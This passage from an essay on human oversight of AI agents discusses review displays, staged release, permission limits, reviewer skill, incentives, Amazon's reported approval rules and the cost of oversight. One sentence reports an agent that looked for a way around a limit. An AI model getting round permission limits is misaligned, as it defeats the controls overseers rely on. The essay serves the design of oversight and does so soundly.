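An overseer who approves one action at a time has a poor view of the whole. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent instead finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together. If the clerk saw each refund among dozens of other postings, a single rising balance might not bother her. If she saw all 12 refunds in one list, with the balance before and after each, she would see that 12 customers owed more after getting money back.

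A plan can give a similar view before the work starts, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. But a plan can't show whether the agent followed it. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that builders make it easy to trace a result to the work that produced it. For example, clicking on a balance could show the bank entries behind it.

Tests of such displays with AI have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people checked and steered an AI's data analysis better when the system split the analysis into goals and assumptions they could edit. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a list of assumptions did little to improve accuracy when they tried it with a web-browsing agent.

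Reviewing a finished job is also too late if the agent has already acted on it. The clerk's list of refunds protects customers only if the ledger keeps the entries as drafts until she approves them.

### Limiting the damage from a missed error

Some remedies work even when the overseer notices nothing at first. An agent without access to the billing program can't send reminders, and a program that sends them in stages gives somebody time to object before the rest go out. Both measures reduce how far an error spreads before someone notices it, which is especially valuable when each wrong item causes several more.

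Suppose one morning's 300 reminders include 12 false ones, and the firm sends a random 30 first. There is about a 72% chance that this batch contains at least one false reminder. If a customer who receives one complains by noon, the firm could stop the rest and spare ten or 11 other customers. In the other 28% of cases the first batch contains no false reminders, and even a customer who gets one may not complain that day. The firm gets a reasonable chance of stopping the error, but receives most of its money half a day later.

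Being able to undo an action can help people notice errors as well as fix them. In Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, people with a correction key missed far fewer rare targets. An approval that takes effect after a minute would give an overseer the same chance to correct herself. The experiment used pictures of household objects, though, so the benefit may not extend to people who approve an agent's actions.

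Staged release and limited permissions are routine practices borrowed from software engineering. Unlike ordinary software, an agent may look for a way around a limit, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. The most direct evidence from agents is for automated checks between them, such as the program that usually kept the error Xie and colleagues planted from reaching the final result.

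### Keeping the skill to judge the work

Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. They also suggest rotating them between different tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The clerk took four hours to reconcile the accounts by hand and now needs half an hour. Doing it by hand one working day in ten would give up a tenth of the time the agent saves.

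Besides giving the clerk practice, those hours would let the firm check the agent. If the agent also ran that night, she could compare its balances with the ones she had worked out independently. If it misread every refund, she would discover this within two working weeks, even if she approved everything else without looking. She would usually miss an error that happened on only one night.

Nobody has shown that such a schedule keeps people good at overseeing agents. The closest evidence in this area is Tkiouat's simulator experiment, where people who alternated between monitoring a car and driving it took over faster than people who had only monitored. That result concerns alertness within a session, but unassisted practice is meant to preserve skill over months or years.

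Unlike rotating tasks, rotating reviewers means losing the knowledge a regular reviewer has built up. Coney recommends moving reviews between teams and bringing in outside experts, because familiarity makes people complacent. But a newcomer wouldn't know, as the clerk does, that refunds pile up after Christmas. A firm could keep her as the main reviewer and have a colleague recheck a sample each week without seeing her conclusions.

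### Owners with authority and time

A named owner gives the firm someone to ask about a problem before it becomes a dispute about blame, but this helps only if the owner can stop the agent. Passi and Singh say organisations should assign oversight only when the overseer has the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the work. For example, a sales manager paid by the number of completed orders is a poor choice to approve an agent's orders.

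*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the classic experiment on the subject, in which participants worked with an automated aid and some were held accountable for parts of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. What a firm holds people accountable for therefore matters. Having to explain her decisions gives the clerk a reason to open the bank's file, which she has a reason to leave closed if she must explain only why the accounts were late.

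That experiment used a simulated flight task, so applying its finding to AI agents is an extrapolation. Accountability can make an overseer try harder, but it cannot give her a clearer display or more time. Penalties for accidents also did not keep Tkiouat's passive drivers alert.

Banks already seem to recognise the problem with incentives. American Banker reports that the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety arrangements. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27%. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer said people rewarded for speed would probably defer to the AI.

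### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

Amazon is the best-known company to have reportedly added human approval after AI-related failures. Its retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

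Amazon has publicly denied reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes a different account in the company's internal documents. An early version of a briefing listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme that requires two people to review each change to any of about 335 critical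 systems.

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because Amazon could introduce a rule for every change to a critical system and still deny introducing one specifically for engineers who use AI. That would not explain the reported sign-off by senior engineers, which remains disputed. Amazon's cloud business separately told the Financial Times that it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier disputed incident, although The Stack points out that it did not say who counts as a peer.

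None of these accounts includes figures on the effect of the extra review, such as outages before and after or the number of errors reviewers caught. Review would probably help when the reviewer knows something that the original source doesn't include. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, while a colleague who looked up the same page would have confirmed the mistake. A second reviewer also may not exercise independent judgment. In Skitka's follow-up, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone.

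Time is another obstacle. If a senior engineer approves five changes a day from each of eight colleagues, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take ten hours a day. Roytburg notes that Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October, though her article doesn't show that this left fewer people to review code.

Amazon's own explanation is that its systems let one team's mistake have a broader effect than it should have. If so, a different remedy, limiting what a single change can affect, would have helped whether or not anyone spotted the bad advice.

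### More friction or fewer approvals

People who study oversight disagree about whether agents should ask for more human judgment or less. Passi and Singh argue for adding deliberate friction at points where someone can inspect, redirect or stop the agent, and Mitchell and colleagues take a similar view. The best evidence for this view comes from the experiments on cognitive forcing. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies they list, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

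Others would take routine approvals away from people, because people do them badly. The best evidence is Anthropic's test, in which an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than paid testers did. The argument is persuasive when someone can write down what the agent must not do, such as deleting files outside a project, but weaker when the decision depends on something the machine has no record of, such as a promise a clerk made to a customer by telephone.

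The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues list automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, and limits that reserve human attention for decisions that do. If a machine handled the routine prompts, people would see fewer prompts and a larger share would be worth rejecting, so they might read each one more carefully. But they would also have less practice at spotting what the machine missed.

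A more radical objection is that human intervention can make results worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person tended to lower performance.

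The calculation for the accounts shows how this can happen. So far it includes only the errors the clerk misses, but she may also introduce errors by changing steps that were correct. Suppose she does this to 1% of the correct steps she reviews.

| Review | Errors that escape | Errors the clerk adds | Total per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All 200 steps, catching 40% | 0.60 | 1.99 | 2.59 |
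| The riskiest 20 steps, catching 80% | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

Reviewing everything now makes the accounts worse than leaving them alone. With an agent this reliable, the full review helps only if she wrongly changes fewer than one correct step in 500, while the targeted review helps if she wrongly changes fewer than about one in 40. The Python programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment rejected 26% of correct assertions, so assuming that she wrongly changes 1% of correct steps is not obviously pessimistic.

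In an office, though, a suspicious clerk will usually look something up before changing it, so most false alarms will take only minutes and leave the accounts unchanged. An agent's reliability can also collapse suddenly, for example when the bank changes a code. Intervention might therefore do slight harm on most days but occasionally prevent a disaster, and an experiment that averages performance over ordinary cases could easily miss that benefit. The objection to intervention is strongest against casual overrides, so it better supports asking for evidence before a correction than removing the clerk's ability to stop the agent.

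### The price of a reviewer's time

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which Pan cites in his article on banks, estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent, and tokens 20% to 25%. McKinsey bases this on its experience with clients and does not say how many banks or agents the figures cover. The estimate is only for customer service, and McKinsey says that tasks such as writing code cost much more in tokens.

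The percentage also leaves out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. And it can rise without anyone doing more checking. If a run costs $1 in tokens and $3 in oversight, oversight makes up 75% of the total. If the price of tokens then halves, the share rises to 86%.

An agent can be a good investment even if it needs a lot of oversight. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the runs in which agents open bank accounts, but estimates that the total cost per customer could still fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

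Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives a less encouraging example in American Banker. He imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He warns that companies have a commercial reason to report the three minutes and leave out the hours of checking.

### Watching the people who watch

A firm may have to monitor overseers to find out whether they are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for approvals that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, fewer disagreements with the agent over time, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance.

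Tracking how often clerks disagree with an agent and how quickly they approve its work can be unfair as well as intrusive. A clerk may disagree less because she has stopped thinking or because the agent has improved, and she may approve faster because she has learned where to look.

People also change their behaviour to suit a measure once something depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the firm requires a minute for every approval, the clerk can leave the window open while she answers her email. If it counts objections, she can query a few harmless entries each morning. Planted errors are harder to game, but she may learn what they look like and search mainly for those.

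Coney's proposal to share results anonymously removes much of the reason to cheat, because a team can learn that it missed six of ten planted errors without anyone losing a bonus. But the manager then can't tell which reviewer needs training. The firm could give each reviewer her own results privately and trust her to ask for help.
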